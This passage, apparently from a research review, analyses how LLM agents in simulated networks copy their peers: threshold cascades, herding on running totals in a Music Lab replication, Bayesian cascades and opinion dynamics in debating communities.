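The model's threshold is neither a fixed number of sharers nor a fixed fraction of contacts. Between the first row and the last, the number of contacts rises nearly eightfold, while the number of sharers needed only doubles or triples. An agent that saw 2 of its 10 contacts share a post shared it at most 1% of the time. An agent that saw 20 of its 100 contacts share a post shared it between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post.

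One plausible explanation is that a contact who hasn't shared a post is weak evidence against it, since that contact may never have seen it. A post with 20 shares then seems popular even if 80 other contacts haven't shared it. The model may also be reacting to the size of the numbers in the prompt. For agents with many contacts, the chance of sharing sometimes falls slightly as more contacts share, which is hard to explain as a social response.

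When agents had only a few contacts, which post they saw mattered more than the threshold table suggests. An agent with three contacts, one of whom had shared the post, passed on the gun post 82% of the time and each of the other three posts at most 23% of the time.

### From one agent's answers to a whole cascade

Baumann and Starnini then ran cascades among 1,000 Mistral agents on three kinds of network. In the first two, links are random, and agents have an average of two contacts in one and five in the other. In the third, each new agent links to three existing ones and favours those that already have many links. Most agents in this network have three to five contacts, but a few hubs have far more, up to 155. A randomly chosen seed agent shares the post at the start. The other agents decide whether to share it each time another of their contacts does, and no agent can undo a share.

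Repeated decisions make well-connected agents even more likely to share. Suppose an agent decides whether to share each time one of its contacts does, with a 5% chance of sharing each time. The chance that it has shared is 10% after two contacts have shared and 64% after twenty have.

To predict a cascade, Baumann and Starnini combine these repeated decisions into the chance that an agent with k contacts has shared by the time m of them have. They suppose that each contact has shared with probability q, and calculate how likely an agent at the end of a link is to have shared. The cascade stops at the lowest q at which the calculated probability equals q. This is Granovetter's rule that a riot stops growing where the curve first meets the diagonal, adjusted for differences in the number of contacts. The cascade's final size jumps when a slightly larger seed makes the lowest meeting point disappear.

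The table gives the tipping seeds that they calculated from the measured responses.

| Post | Two contacts on average | Five contacts on average | Network with hubs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Migration must be limited | 21% | 10% | 6% |
| Migration must be stopped | above 30% | 21% | 13% |
| Police should be defunded | 19% | 14% | 10% |
| Right to own a gun | 1.6% | 6% | 4% |

In the networks with five contacts and with hubs, all four posts spread abruptly. The cascade stayed small below the tipping seed and spread to most of the network above it. In the sparsest network, three posts spread continuously, and a larger seed produced a larger cascade.

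The gun post was the exception there, jumping to 73% of agents from a seed of 1.6%. That is close to the maximum, because only about 80% of agents belong to the main connected part of such a network. The difference is explained by Watts's sum, which is 0.79 for the gun post in this network and between 0.03 and 0.33 for the others. At 0.79, each sharer leads to a chain of nearly five sharers on average, counting itself, compared with 1.5 at 0.33. A small seed of the gun post therefore soon produces many agents with two sharing contacts.

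The cascades among real Mistral agents closely followed the predictions, including the tipping seeds. This was bound to happen if the measurements were accurate, because the agents have no memory and are given only the post and the two numbers. However, the police post spread slightly earlier than predicted, and so did the post about limiting migration, though by less. The prompts were the same, so the measurements and the simulations must have differed in some other way.

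These jumps again show that agents with gradual response curves can produce an abrupt change in a group. They are weaker evidence of a phase transition. Every network had 1,000 agents, so only the theory shows that the change sharpens as the network grows. Agents also couldn't undo a share, so the experiment couldn't test whether the same network can settle in either of two states and switch between them.

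### What goes wrong with an average agent

Applying one response curve to every agent takes fewer measurements, but it can underestimate the seed a post needs to take over a network. Baumann and Starnini tested this by averaging their curves over every number of contacts that occurs in a network. In the network with hubs, agents with ten or more contacts make up 11% of the population but 94% of this average, because each number of contacts has equal weight however many agents have it. For the post about limiting migration, the average curve has a threshold of about 20%, whereas most agents in the network have one between 37% and 46%. The seed predicted from the average curve is therefore 1% or less for every post in this network, but the seeds actually needed are 4–13%.

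For the gun post in the sparsest network, the average instead underestimates sharing. It gives an agent with one sharer among three contacts a 45% chance of sharing rather than 82%, and so fails to predict the cascade.

A plain average is a weak baseline, since few people measuring a network would give a rare hub the same weight as hundreds of ordinary agents. Weighting each curve by how many agents it describes reduces the average error in predicted cascade size from 14 to 9 percentage points. Weighting by how often a link leads to those agents reduces it to about 8. With either weighting, the error was still at least 3 points for every post and network.

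An experimenter can't apply a curve measured in a large, fully connected group to agents with a handful of contacts. Baumann and Starnini applied the curve for 155 contacts to every agent. Every post took over every network from a seed of 0.5% when they matched agents by the fraction of their contacts who shared a post, but hardly anything spread when they matched them by the number.

That warning doesn't apply to the naming games of Passaro and colleagues, where agents see only their last five encounters. Those encounters don't reveal how many contacts an agent has, so one set of measured responses can serve for all agents.

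The thresholds come from one small model, one prompt and four posts. An instruction to maximise engagement may make a model especially sensitive to how many people support a post. In Baumann and Starnini's summary, the evidence on people is mixed. Among Skype users, adoption thresholds measured as a share of contacts did not appear to depend on the number of contacts. On Twitter, highly connected users were less likely to share any particular message, because more messages competed for their attention. The Mistral agents saw one post at a time, with its supporters already counted, so they did not have to divide their attention among posts.

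### Does a larger group pull harder?

Three claims about the effect of more peers seem to conflict. De Marzo and colleagues found that the majority force β weakened as groups grew, which limits how many agents can agree. In Okawa's model of debate, each peer adds a pull, so β grows in proportion to the number of peers an agent sees. Baumann and Starnini found that the threshold falls as the number of peers grows.

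The first claim is about the slope of the response curve and the third is about its midpoint, so both could be true. In the experiment by De Marzo and colleagues, swapping the labels fixed the midpoint at an even split. The threshold can be far below 50% only when the two options differ, as sharing and not sharing do. In the S-shaped formula, a fall in the threshold from 31% to 10% means that the bias h towards sharing rises from 0.38 to 0.8.

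But separating slope from midpoint doesn't remove the conflict. Mistral agents almost never share when hardly any of their contacts have. Their chance of sharing rises from near zero to one half over about 31 percentage points of support when they have 20 contacts, and over about 10 points when they have 152. If the S-shaped formula roughly holds, the curve must be about three times as steep with 152 contacts as with 20. Baumann and Starnini describe their result as agreeing with the weakening majority force, but that would make the curve flatter with more contacts, and on this estimate it gets steeper.

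| | Slope with more peers | Midpoint with more peers |
|---|---|---|
| De Marzo and colleagues, two neutral labels | falls in most models tested | fixed at 50% |
| Okawa's debate formula | rises in proportion | moves towards 50% |
| Baumann and Starnini, sharing a post | rises, as estimated here | falls from about 31% to 10% |

Okawa's formula fits the slope for the Mistral agents better but gets the midpoint wrong. It predicts that as the number of peers grows, their combined influence outweighs the agent's fixed leaning and the threshold approaches 50%. An agent with a threshold of 30% among 20 contacts would have a threshold of about 47% among 152. The Mistral agents' threshold moved in the opposite direction, probably because contacts who stay silent influence an agent less than those who share.

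In *Physics of Agents*, El, Paeng and colleagues (2026) also add up the influence of every contact. They fitted their rule to thousands of communities, mostly of 32 agents, that exchanged messages over friendly and unfriendly ties. The rule predicted the next answers of GPT-4o-mini agents well, even on kinds of network not used in the fit. This is only weak evidence that agents sum their contacts' influence rather than average it, because El and colleagues scored which answer the rule made more likely. A sum and an average over the same contacts always point in the same direction, so they predict the same answer unless the agent's own leaning is strong enough to outweigh its contacts.

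The first two claims can't both hold over the same range of group sizes. Okawa's debates had about ten agents, while De Marzo and colleagues tested groups of 10 to 1,000. Influence could grow with the first few peers and then level off or weaken. It can't keep growing in proportion to the number of peers for long, because β would then rise 25-fold between 20 and 500 peers. In later tests with real opinions over that range, De Marzo and colleagues found that β stayed stable or rose only slightly.

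The format of the prompt may account for much of the remaining difference. In the experiment by De Marzo and colleagues, agents read a list of names and labels. When Itkin added totals to that list, GPT-4o's majority force stopped falling. Baumann and Starnini gave their agents totals from the start. Testing one model on both tasks in both formats, with the same numbers of peers, would show how much of the difference comes from the format and how much from what a silent peer means in each task.

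### When the shape of the network decides

Even if every agent has the same threshold, who sees whom can determine whether a group agrees. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert tested this with 100 Gemini 1.5 Flash agents on ten networks. One network connected every agent to all the others, and in most of the rest each agent had 19 contacts. They asked each agent whether it felt positive about green energy because of its financial benefits. In their tests with ten peers, agents changed a "Yes" answer at 55% disagreement and a "No" answer only at 95%.

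When 80% of the agents started with "No", all ten networks became unanimous in every run, within about five rounds. When 80% started with "Yes", the result depended on the network. The lattice, in which agents see only their nearest neighbours, always reached consensus, in 4.8 rounds on average. The fully connected network and two others, including the most tightly clustered one, never reached consensus. Two networks in which a few agents link separate parts reached it in only 40% and 50% of runs.

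Mehdizadeh and Hilbert attribute the second result to the difficulty of moving agents from "Yes" to "No", but their own thresholds for this question suggest that moving them from "No" to "Yes" is harder. An agent in either minority faces about 80% disagreement, which is enough to switch a "Yes" agent (55% needed) but not a "No" agent (95% needed). In the fully connected network every agent sees nearly the same split, so no agent in the "No" minority ever sees enough disagreement to switch.

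With 19 randomly placed contacts, about 8% of the "No" agents would by chance have at least 18 contacts saying "Yes". Some of these agents switch, which exposes other "No" agents to more "Yes" answers. The lattice may help because one such switch can lead a whole neighbourhood to say "Yes". A "No" agent beside an area where every agent says "Yes" has half its contacts there, so it needs nearly all of the other half to say "Yes" before it switches. In the most clustered network, agents form groups whose members nearly all see one another, and each group can get stuck as the fully connected network does. The exact rates are uncertain with only ten runs per network, but this shows how seeing fewer peers can help a group agree.

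Han, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, found the more familiar pattern, in which agents agree faster when they have more contacts. Seven agents judged whether 448 claims from a fact-checking site were true, and each saw between two and six others. In most conditions, a formula combined the agents' answers and converted the result into a verdict using a cut-off of 0.5. The researchers chose that cut-off, so those conditions don't measure the agents' own threshold.

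The condition without the formula is more informative about the agents, because they revised their answers only from what their neighbours had written. In this condition, GPT-4o agents took 6.9 rounds to reach agreement when each had two neighbours and 5.0 when each had six. Accuracy rose from 71% to 76%. GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.3 70B agents showed almost the same changes. The accuracy gain is uncertain, since the standard errors were as high as nine points.

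Agents can agree faster without each one being more strongly influenced by its peers. In a group of seven, agents with six neighbours see everyone else's answers, so they all see nearly the same majority, while agents with two neighbours often see different ones. Han and colleagues warn that dense networks also produced more wrong verdicts held with high confidence. They also say that giving peers more weight speeds up consensus, but their results show the opposite. With two neighbours, GPT-4o agents took 6.4 rounds to agree when the formula used only peers' answers and 5.0 when it used only their own. An agent's own answer already reflects what it has read from its neighbours, so the formula doesn't cleanly separate independence from conformity.

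In naming games with 1,000 to 100,000 simulated agents, Passaro and colleagues also found that agents in sparse networks usually took longer to agree. With four contacts each, agents using QwQ-32B's responses took up to 12 times as long as when any two agents could meet. With 16 contacts, they took at most 1.8 times as long. With Llama 3.1 70B's responses, however, the sparse network was the fastest for some word pairs.

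For the pair "young" and "old", Llama groups never agreed when any two agents could meet, but always did when each agent had four fixed contacts. When Passaro and colleagues kept four contacts per agent but reshuffled them before every encounter, the groups again failed to agree. Repeated meetings with the same partners, rather than the small number of partners, made consensus possible.

Position matters even more when some agents are committed to another word. In the network with the largest hubs, the median share of committed agents needed to overturn a convention was 16% when they held random positions, 35% when they were the least connected agents, and 3% when they were the hubs. Hubs have more influence because they take part in many more encounters, not because they are more persuasive in each one.

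## Do agents that see running totals herd more than people?

Software often shows an agent only a running total of how many others have chosen each option. In the most direct comparison with people so far, most language models followed these totals much more than people did, though three of the most capable models herded about as much as people. People's early mistakes also tended to fade as more people chose, while the models' mistakes did not reliably fade. In this section, "threshold" means a strength of influence, except in the discussion of Bayesian agents, where it means a level of belief.

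### Music Lab

For *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) built a website where 14,341 people, mostly recruited from a site for teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some participants saw only the names of the songs and bands, so their downloads measured each song's appeal without social influence. The others entered one of eight parallel "worlds", each starting with zero downloads, where they could also see how often earlier participants in the same world had downloaded each song.

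The researchers ran this experiment, known as Music Lab, twice. In one version, the songs appeared in a grid in random order. In the other, they appeared in a single column with the most downloaded song at the top.

In all 16 social worlds, downloads were more concentrated on a few songs than among people choosing independently. Different worlds also had different hits. Both effects were stronger with the ranked list. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

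### How people's choices corrected themselves

A longer experiment might have removed some of these differences. *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* (van de Rijt, 2019) divided each world's downloads into an earlier and a later half and compared both with the independent ranking. The later half matched that ranking better in 15 of the 16 worlds. With the grid, the average rank correlation rose from 0.63 to 0.78, about as high as it could be for samples of that size. With the ranked list, it rose from 0.57 to 0.66, short of the 0.75 that independent choosers would have produced.

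Van de Rijt suggests that the download counts helped participants find good songs. The earliest participants had no guide to the 48 unknown songs, so many missed the best ones. Later participants could start with songs that others had downloaded after listening to them.

In *Leading the Herd Astray*, Salganik and Watts (2008) reversed the popularity counts partway through an experiment with 12,207 participants, so that the most popular song appeared to be the least popular. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. But in all 20 pairs of songs where the reversal had favoured the weaker song, van de Rijt found that the better one was regaining ground.

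He then ran a longer experiment with seven questions, such as which of two artworks people preferred. When people chose independently, 31% to 41% picked the less popular option. He gave that option a false starting lead of about 93 to 7 and let about 3,500 people choose in turn. The lead disappeared on all seven questions, and the majority went to the option people preferred when choosing independently.

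When van de Rijt let each person pick only from the options chosen by two random predecessors, the less popular option kept its lead on two of the seven questions. Many people never had the chance to choose the better option. He concludes that lasting mistakes usually come from limited access to alternatives rather than from an urge to copy.

### When can a false lead last?

*The marginal majority effect* (Gelastopoulos, Analytis and colleagues, 2024) applies the voting models' settling condition to two options that differ in appeal. It proves that a majority for the less appealing option can last if, at some share above one half, the chance of choosing that option exceeds its share. Otherwise the majority shifts to the more appealing option.

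They apply this rule to an S-shaped curve for two options, where people split 60 to 40 between the options when neither is ahead. A false lead can last only if the majority force β is above about 1.5, which matches the boundary derived earlier for groups that keep revising.

Gelastopoulos and colleagues found in real data that people often respond more to which option is ahead than to the size of its lead. The chance of choosing an option jumps when it overtakes its rival and changes less after that. They compared this jump with the difference in appeal between the two options on 57 questions from three experiments. The less appealing option finished ahead in at least one run on 27 of the 28 questions where the jump was larger than the difference in appeal, but on only 5 of the other 29.

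On 20 of the 57 questions, participants learned only which political party supported a statement more, not by how much. Lock-in occurred on 19 of those 20. Showing only the leader hides a shrinking lead, which makes a mistake harder to correct than when participants see full totals.

### The same experiment with language models

Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, repeated Music Lab with 13 language models. They generated 48 new songs with AI so that no model could know a song's popularity from its training. The agents received only titles and lyrics.

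Each agent had an age, a gender, a country and two favourite genres. It read all 48 titles and picked four songs, then read their lyrics and decided whether to recommend each one. Every recommendation added one to that song's total before the next agent chose.

For each model, the researchers created 17 separate worlds:

| Influence | Worlds | Agents in each | What agents saw |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1,440 | Titles in random order |
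| Weak | 8 | 720 | Titles in random order, with running totals |
| Strong | 8 | 720 | Titles ranked by running total, with the totals |

This makes 12,960 agents per model and 168,480 in all. Every agent in a world used the same model, acted once and exchanged no messages with the others.

### Divergence and unpredictability

Hashemi and colleagues mainly used two measures. Divergence compares a world with the independent one, and unpredictability compares parallel worlds with each other.

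Suppose there are only two songs, and independent agents give each of them half of their recommendations. In one social world the split is 80 to 20, and in another it is 20 to 80. For divergence, the researchers take each song's share in the social world, multiply it by the logarithm of that share divided by its independent share, and add up the results. Both worlds have the same divergence:

0.8 ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.5) ≈ 0.19.

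Unpredictability is the average difference in a song's share between worlds, which is 0.6 here. If both worlds had split 80 to 20 in favour of the same song, divergence would still be 0.19, but unpredictability would be zero.

High divergence might therefore just mean that running totals amplify a slight preference that all the agents share. High unpredictability is better evidence that early choices determine the outcome, because the worlds start out identical.

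### How much the models herded

Running totals raised both measures for every model. On average, the models' divergence was about nine times the human figure under weak influence and about four times under strong influence. The gap narrowed because ranking the songs raised people's divergence nearly fourfold (inferred from the two ratios) but raised the models' average by only 65%.

The models varied widely around these averages. Five of the 13 were reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. The other eight diverged 2.4 times as far as these five under weak influence and 3.2 times as far under strong influence. Under strong influence, GPT-5 came close to the human figure, while the result for Gemma 3 4B, the smallest model, was more than eight times as high as the human figure.

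Unpredictability is easier to interpret as the share of recommendations that would have to move to different songs for two worlds to match. Under strong influence, this share was about 70% for the non-reasoning models and 37% for the reasoning models, compared with about 7% for two groups of the same non-reasoning model choosing independently. Under weak influence, every model was more unpredictable than people, but under strong influence, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were slightly more predictable than people.

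Hashemi and colleagues also compared two predictors of a song's success. One was its independent appeal, meaning its share of recommendations in the independent world. The other was its share among the first 30 agents in its own world. The table gives the correlation of each with later success, which for independent appeal means the song's share among all agents in its world.

| Predictor and level of influence | People | Reasoning models | Non-reasoning models |
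|---|---|---|---|
| Independent appeal, weak | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.49 |
| Independent appeal, strong | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.34 |
| First 30 choosers, weak | 0.32 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| First 30 choosers, strong | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.93 |

In the strong-influence worlds of Gemma 3 4B, the choices of the first 30 agents predicted later success almost perfectly (0.998), while independent appeal hardly predicted it (0.12). Those early choices effectively determined what became popular among the next 690 agents.

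But copying explains only part of the high figures for the first 30 agents. Agents using the same model share tastes, so early and late agents would agree to some extent even if they saw no totals. Repeating the calculation in the independent world would show how much of the correlation comes from shared taste.

The first two rows also complicate the main comparison. By this measure, reasoning models stayed as close to their independent choices as people did under weak influence, and closer under strong influence, even though their average divergence was higher than people's. Both measures depend on how concentrated the independent choices are, and the models' were much more concentrated, with an average Gini coefficient of 0.45 (0 means equal shares), compared with 0.19 for people. Even moderate success for a song with almost no independent support adds a lot to divergence, and the correlation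 tends to stay high when a few songs are far ahead from the start. So divergence probably exaggerates the gap between models and people, and the correlation probably understates it.

The results did not depend on a high sampling temperature. Lowering it from 1.0 to 0.7 for the non-reasoning models slightly increased both divergence and unpredictability. Much of the variation probably came from the prompts, since each agent had its own persona and, except in the ranked lists, its own order of titles. The same seems to have been true in the experiments with neutral labels.

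When agents could read 12 songs instead of four, average divergence under strong influence fell from 1.19 to 0.75. This fits van de Rijt's argument about access, since even a good song can't gain recommendations if nobody reads it.

### Did the models correct themselves?

Hashemi and colleagues applied van de Rijt's test to the models by comparing the earlier and later halves of each world. The changes went in both directions and averaged close to zero under strong influence. The models showed no consistent improvement like that seen in 15 of the 16 human worlds.

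This result means different things for different models. GPT-5's worlds already matched its independent choices closely, with a correlation of 0.89 under weak influence, so there was little to correct. Under strong influence, Gemma 3 4B's worlds kept the early ranking even though it needed a lot of correction.

Agents can correct an early mistake in their world only if they look beyond the popular songs or reject some of them after reading the lyrics. An agent that picks songs by popularity and recommends nearly all of them makes those songs more popular still. The share of popular songs that agents reject after reading would therefore be a useful measure of whether they can correct such a mistake.

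Hashemi and colleagues acknowledge that a longer run might have produced a correction. In the models of herders in a line, a group that corrects itself slowly can look permanently stuck for thousands of choices.

### How fair is the comparison with people?

The experiments differed in several ways that could affect herding:

- People listened to songs, while agents read lyrics. If lyrics give less to judge by than a recording does, they leave more room for popularity to matter.
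- People downloaded songs for themselves, while agents decided what to recommend to others. Other people's recommendations are more relevant to that decision, so an agent could reasonably give them more weight.
- People could try as many songs as they liked, and on average tried just under four. Every agent had to pick exactly four.
- Under weak influence, people saw a grid and agents saw a list. Under strong influence both saw a ranked list, but people were much more likely to choose songs near the top wherever the program placed them.

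The last difference makes people look more influenced by popularity than they were, because some of them would have picked the songs at the top of the list even without seeing totals. Most models showed little preference for any position when the order was random. Hashemi and colleagues therefore argue that their results probably understate the gap under strong influence. They suggest checking this by listing the least popular songs first, which would separate a preference for popular songs from a preference for the top of the list.

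The first two differences may have made agents look more prone to herding. Hashemi and colleagues treat the human figures only as a rough benchmark and call for a matched experiment in which people do the same task as the agents. The comparison between models is much firmer, since all 13 had the same songs and instructions. The gap between the most capable reasoning models and people is small enough that the differences in design could explain it.

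### Can three levels of influence reveal a critical point?

The experiment can't show whether herding begins at a particular strength of influence, because "none", "weak" and "strong" are three different displays rather than points on a numerical scale. A critical point could lie below "weak" for some models and above "strong" for others, or it might not exist. All the social worlds had 720 agents, so the experiment couldn't test whether the change becomes sharper in larger groups.

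The differences between worlds don't settle the question either, since slow correction could also have produced them.

A better test would show the totals to only some of the agents and vary that share from 0 to 100%, in worlds of several sizes. With just two songs, the rule proved by Gelastopoulos and colleagues would predict the critical point. Suppose agents without totals choose the songs 60 to 40, and agents who see totals follow the S-shaped curve with β = 2. A lasting majority for the less appealing song is then possible only if at least about 81% of agents see the totals. If the change became sharper near the predicted share as the worlds grew, that would be good evidence of a phase transition.

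### When should an agent ignore its own evidence?

An agent can have good reason to copy others, since their choices may contain useful information. Jain and Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Interacting Large Language Model Agents. Bayesian Social Learning Based Interpretable Models*, use cascade theory to calculate when an agent should stop relying on its own evidence.

Each agent in this study has two parts. A language model labels a private text, for example as hate speech or not. A separate program then uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, to combine that label with a belief based on earlier agents' decisions. Later agents see the agent's decision but not its text or label.

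Suppose the label is right 80% of the time and both kinds of error are equally bad. A label that contradicts the shared belief divides the odds by four. If the shared belief in one answer is 70%, the odds are 7 to 3, and a contrary label reduces them to 7 to 12, so the agent changes its decision. If the belief is 90%, the odds are 9 to 1, and a contrary label reduces them only to 9 to 4, so the agent makes the same decision whatever its own text contains.

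The thresholds are therefore beliefs of 20% and 80%. Private evidence can change the decision when the belief is between them, and outside that range the agents are in a cascade. Jain and Krishnamurthy prove that a cascade is certain to start eventually, even if each agent also sees the labels of a fixed number of recent predecessors.

They demonstrated it with the open-weight model Mixtral-8x7B, which had to decide whether a user was spreading hate speech. In one run, the agents started with a 66% belief in the right answer and still ended in a cascade on the wrong one. Two wrong labels at the start are enough to cause this. If the labels are independent and 80% accurate, only about 5% of runs from that starting belief would end in a wrong cascade, so the demonstration shows a possible failure rather than a common one.

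It also doesn't show how language models respond to their peers, because the language model in each agent only labels the text and the Bayesian program handles the earlier decisions. The cascade follows from the program's rule, so it would occur with any labelling tool of the same accuracy.

People don't follow this rule closely. In an experiment with coloured balls that van de Rijt reanalysed, about 77% of participants chose the wrong urn when roughly 90% of their predecessors had done so, whereas Bayesian agents in a cascade would all have chosen it. As in the experiment by Hino and colleagues, the group could still correct itself through people's own signals.

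Jain and Krishnamurthy propose a similar remedy for agents, in which early agents share their private labels until the group has enough evidence. They also say that a more accurate language model delays herding, but cascades actually start sooner. If the labels are 90% accurate, the belief needed for a cascade rises from 80% to 90%, but each decision also shifts the belief further. Two matching decisions from an even start are therefore still enough, and more accurate agents reach them sooner. The benefit of accuracy is that fewer cascades are wrong, about 1% instead of 6%.

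### Do more capable models herd less or more?

In the experiment by Hashemi and colleagues, models that scored higher on a broad index of capability herded less. The rank correlation between score and divergence was −0.85 under strong influence and −0.55 under weak influence. The correlation between score and unpredictability relative to independent choice was about −0.7 under both. But De Marzo and colleagues found that more capable models followed the majority more strongly when choosing between meaningless labels.

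Both results could be right if capable models rely on the majority only when they have no basis for their own judgement. The S-shaped curve allows for this, since a strong preference can outweigh a high majority force. The Bayesian account does as well, because an agent that reads its evidence more accurately keeps using it at a level of shared belief where a less accurate agent would ignore its own.

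Some earlier results support this explanation. Claude Opus 4.8 almost always followed even slight majorities in Itkin's tests with neutral letters, while the related Claude Sonnet 4.6 was among the models least affected by running totals for songs. In Rajasekaran and Vasileiou's tests, leading models almost never followed their peers to a word far in meaning from their own favourite.

But the two experiments also differed in other ways, and GPT-4o was the only model in both. De Marzo and colleagues showed agents a long list of names and labels, which weaker models may have struggled to read, while Hashemi and colleagues showed them totals. A weak model could therefore have seemed independent when it missed the majority in the list, and conformist when totals made the majority obvious.

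Reasoning is another possible cause. The five reasoning models had an average capability score of 32, compared with 11 for the eight non-reasoning models, so the effects of capability and reasoning are hard to separate in this experiment. Among the non-reasoning models, those with higher scores tended to stay closer to their independent choices under strong influence, but the rank correlation of about 0.6 could be due to chance. Soffer and colleagues found that reasoning halved conformity on questions with a right answer. The ten models that De Marzo and colleagues tested with meaningless labels all date from before reasoning models were common.

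Having a basis for judgement probably explains part of the disagreement, but we can't tell how much from the existing experiments. One way to find out would be to rerun the song experiment without lyrics and with random codes instead of titles. If judgement is the main reason, the most capable models should then follow the totals at least as closely as the weaker ones. Repeating both versions with reasoning switched on and off, and with a list of individual choices instead of totals, would separate the other two explanations.

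## Does exchanging reasons change the outcome?

In most of the experiments so far, agents saw only what their peers had chosen. Agents that also read their peers' arguments might escape a wrong majority more easily, because a right answer may be easier to defend than a wrong one. In the largest test of this, groups that discussed mathematics problems moved from a wrong majority to a right one more often than the reverse. But in another experiment debate did no better than a simple vote, and in a third many groups couldn't agree on a number. In this section, "threshold" means the critical point (a strength of influence) unless it refers to the share of agents that must start with the right answer.

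### Ten thousand communities

El and colleagues simulated just over 10,000 communities, most of them with 32 agents. In the main experiment, every agent in a community used the same model: GPT-4o-mini, Gemma 3n E4B, Qwen3.5-9B or Llama 3.1 8B. Each community considered either one of 40 competition mathematics problems, with a right and a wrong answer to choose between, or one of 20 political statements, such as "Mandatory vaccination violates bodily autonomy". For the mathematics problems, each agent also received the worked solution to a different problem, as a form of expertise. For the political statements, each agent played a person with a particular background and personality.

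Links between agents were either friendly or unfriendly. An agent's prompt listed messages from contacts it "tends to agree with" separately from messages from those it tends to disagree with. Agents in the random networks had 3.5 contacts on average. In each of eight rounds, every agent answered the question five times and took its more frequent answer as its position. It then sent its contacts a two-sentence message with that position and its strongest reason. Agents saw only the latest messages and not their own earlier answers.

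Two features of the design affect the results. The researchers prompted agents to give a gut answer to the mathematics problems, without any working. They also kept only the questions on which the agents' answers varied most, because communities that agree from the start have nothing to change.

### Indifference, polarization and consensus

El and colleagues describe each community by its group opinion and its conviction. An agent's opinion is the average of its five answers, each scored +1 or −1. Group opinion is the average of the agents' opinions, and conviction is the average of their squared opinions. An agent that gives the same answer five times has an opinion of +1 or −1, which squares to 1, while an agent that splits three to two has an opinion of ±0.2, which squares to 0.04.

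A community is indifferent when conviction is low, polarized when conviction is high and the two camps are of similar size, and in consensus when conviction is high and one camp is much larger. Conviction rose for all four models on both kinds of question, and communities moved from indifference towards polarization or consensus.

However, the researchers set the boundaries between regimes separately for each model and kind of question, so that each regime contains about a third of the observations. As a result, a firmly held 70 to 30 split among GPT-4o-mini agents on a political statement counts as consensus, while a Gemma community in which 99% of answers to a mathematics problem agree can count as polarized. The choice of questions also meant that communities started out undecided, so conviction had more room to rise than to fall.

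Some communities that started with a majority of at least 60 to 40 ended closer to an even split or with a majority for the other side. The share of such communities reached 11–12% with GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3.5-9B.

### Predicting who changes sides

El and colleagues fitted a rule for an agent's next answer, which can be written as

log-odds = aF + bU + g.

F is the number of friendly contacts with a given answer minus the number with the other answer, and U is the same difference for unfriendly contacts. The agent's own leaning, g, depends on its profile and the question. This is the same S-shaped response curve as before, except that friendly and unfriendly contacts influence the agent separately.

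For GPT-4o-mini on mathematics, the friendly pull a is 3.03 and the unfriendly pull b is 0.18. An agent with no leaning and one friendly contact would give that contact's answer 95% of the time, compared with 54% if the contact were unfriendly. Across all models and questions, the friendly pull ranged from 0.99 to 3.03. The unfriendly pull was never above 0.73, and it was clearly negative only for GPT-4o-mini on politics (−0.47). Two camps can stay divided only if unfriendly contacts push agents away strongly, so these values favour consensus over polarization.

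The researchers fitted the rule on half of the questions and tested it on the other half. They scored it so that always predicting "no change" would earn 50%. The rule scored 75–86% at predicting the next round, and 61–77% at predicting the whole run from the first answers alone. On new random networks, these scores changed by at most 2.4 points. With GPT-4o-mini, the rule also worked on other kinds of network, scoring 85–98% for the next round and 60–89% for whole runs.

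Much of this success may come from a general pull towards the majority. In a simpler rule, every agent responds to the average of the whole community, regardless of who its contacts are. For three of the four models, the simpler rule scored within four points of the full rule on whole mathematics runs. In a separate community of 64 agents, half using GPT-5.6 Sol and half DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the simpler rule scored 71% on such runs and the full rule 67%.

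Chance also affects the outcome. When the researchers reran a community with the same agents, question and network, it often ended differently. The full rule still reproduced the frequency of each type of outcome to within about three points on average for mathematics and five for politics.

The fitted rule uses only the agents' positions and ignores the text of their messages. Reasons could still have an effect, because every message contained both a position and a reason, and the fitted pull combines the two. Running the same communities with agents exchanging only positions would separate the two effects. In the single-agent tests by Cho and colleagues, reasons had an effect, though hardly any on questions of opinion.

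### The ordered side of the critical point

To see where the communities lie relative to the critical point, El and colleagues divided the fitted log-odds by a temperature, which is separate from the sampling temperature. A value of 1 leaves the rule unchanged, and higher values make agents more random. The researchers simulated the rule for 500 rounds at each of 41 temperatures and measured how much the size of the majority fluctuated. They took the temperature where it fluctuated most as the critical temperature.

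The average peak was above 1 for every model and both kinds of question. The real communities therefore appear to be on the ordered side, where an even, undecided split is unstable. El and colleagues use this to explain why conviction grows.

A peak at a temperature above 1 is weak evidence of herding, though, because agents that ignore one another can also produce one. If 32 independent agents each picked the same option 73% of the time at a temperature of 1, the fluctuations in their majority would peak at a temperature of about 1.3.

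The fitted pulls are better evidence. A rule without peer influence predicted answers no better than chance for three of the four models. In the units used earlier for agents on a square grid, the friendly pulls correspond to a coupling of 0.5 to 1.5, above the critical value of 0.441. So the communities are probably on the ordered side. But the researchers calculated all the peaks for communities of 32, so they couldn't show that the change gets sharper as communities grow.

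### Mathematics and politics

On mathematics, communities with all four models switched from a wrong majority to a right one more often than from right to wrong. The majority's accuracy improved strongly over the eight rounds for Gemma, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen.

On political statements, communities with three of the four models drifted to the right:

| Model | Right-leaning at the start | Right-leaning after eight rounds | Switched from left to right | Switched from right to left |
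|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3n E4B | 75% | 96% | 23% | 1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 52% | 67% | 33% | 18% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 30% | 37% | 8% | 3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53% | slightly lower | 13% | 15% |

These figures come from only 12 statements, so each statement accounts for about 8 percentage points. A single statement could explain the drift for GPT-4o-mini, but not the drift for Gemma. GPT-4o-mini communities started on the left and moved right, so discussion did not simply amplify their initial leaning.

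Communities can also herd towards an answer because of where it appears. The researchers placed the right answer in each of the two positions equally often. Yet on mathematics questions, the share of Llama communities favouring one of the positions fell from 39% to 16%, so at most 66% could have ended with the right answer.

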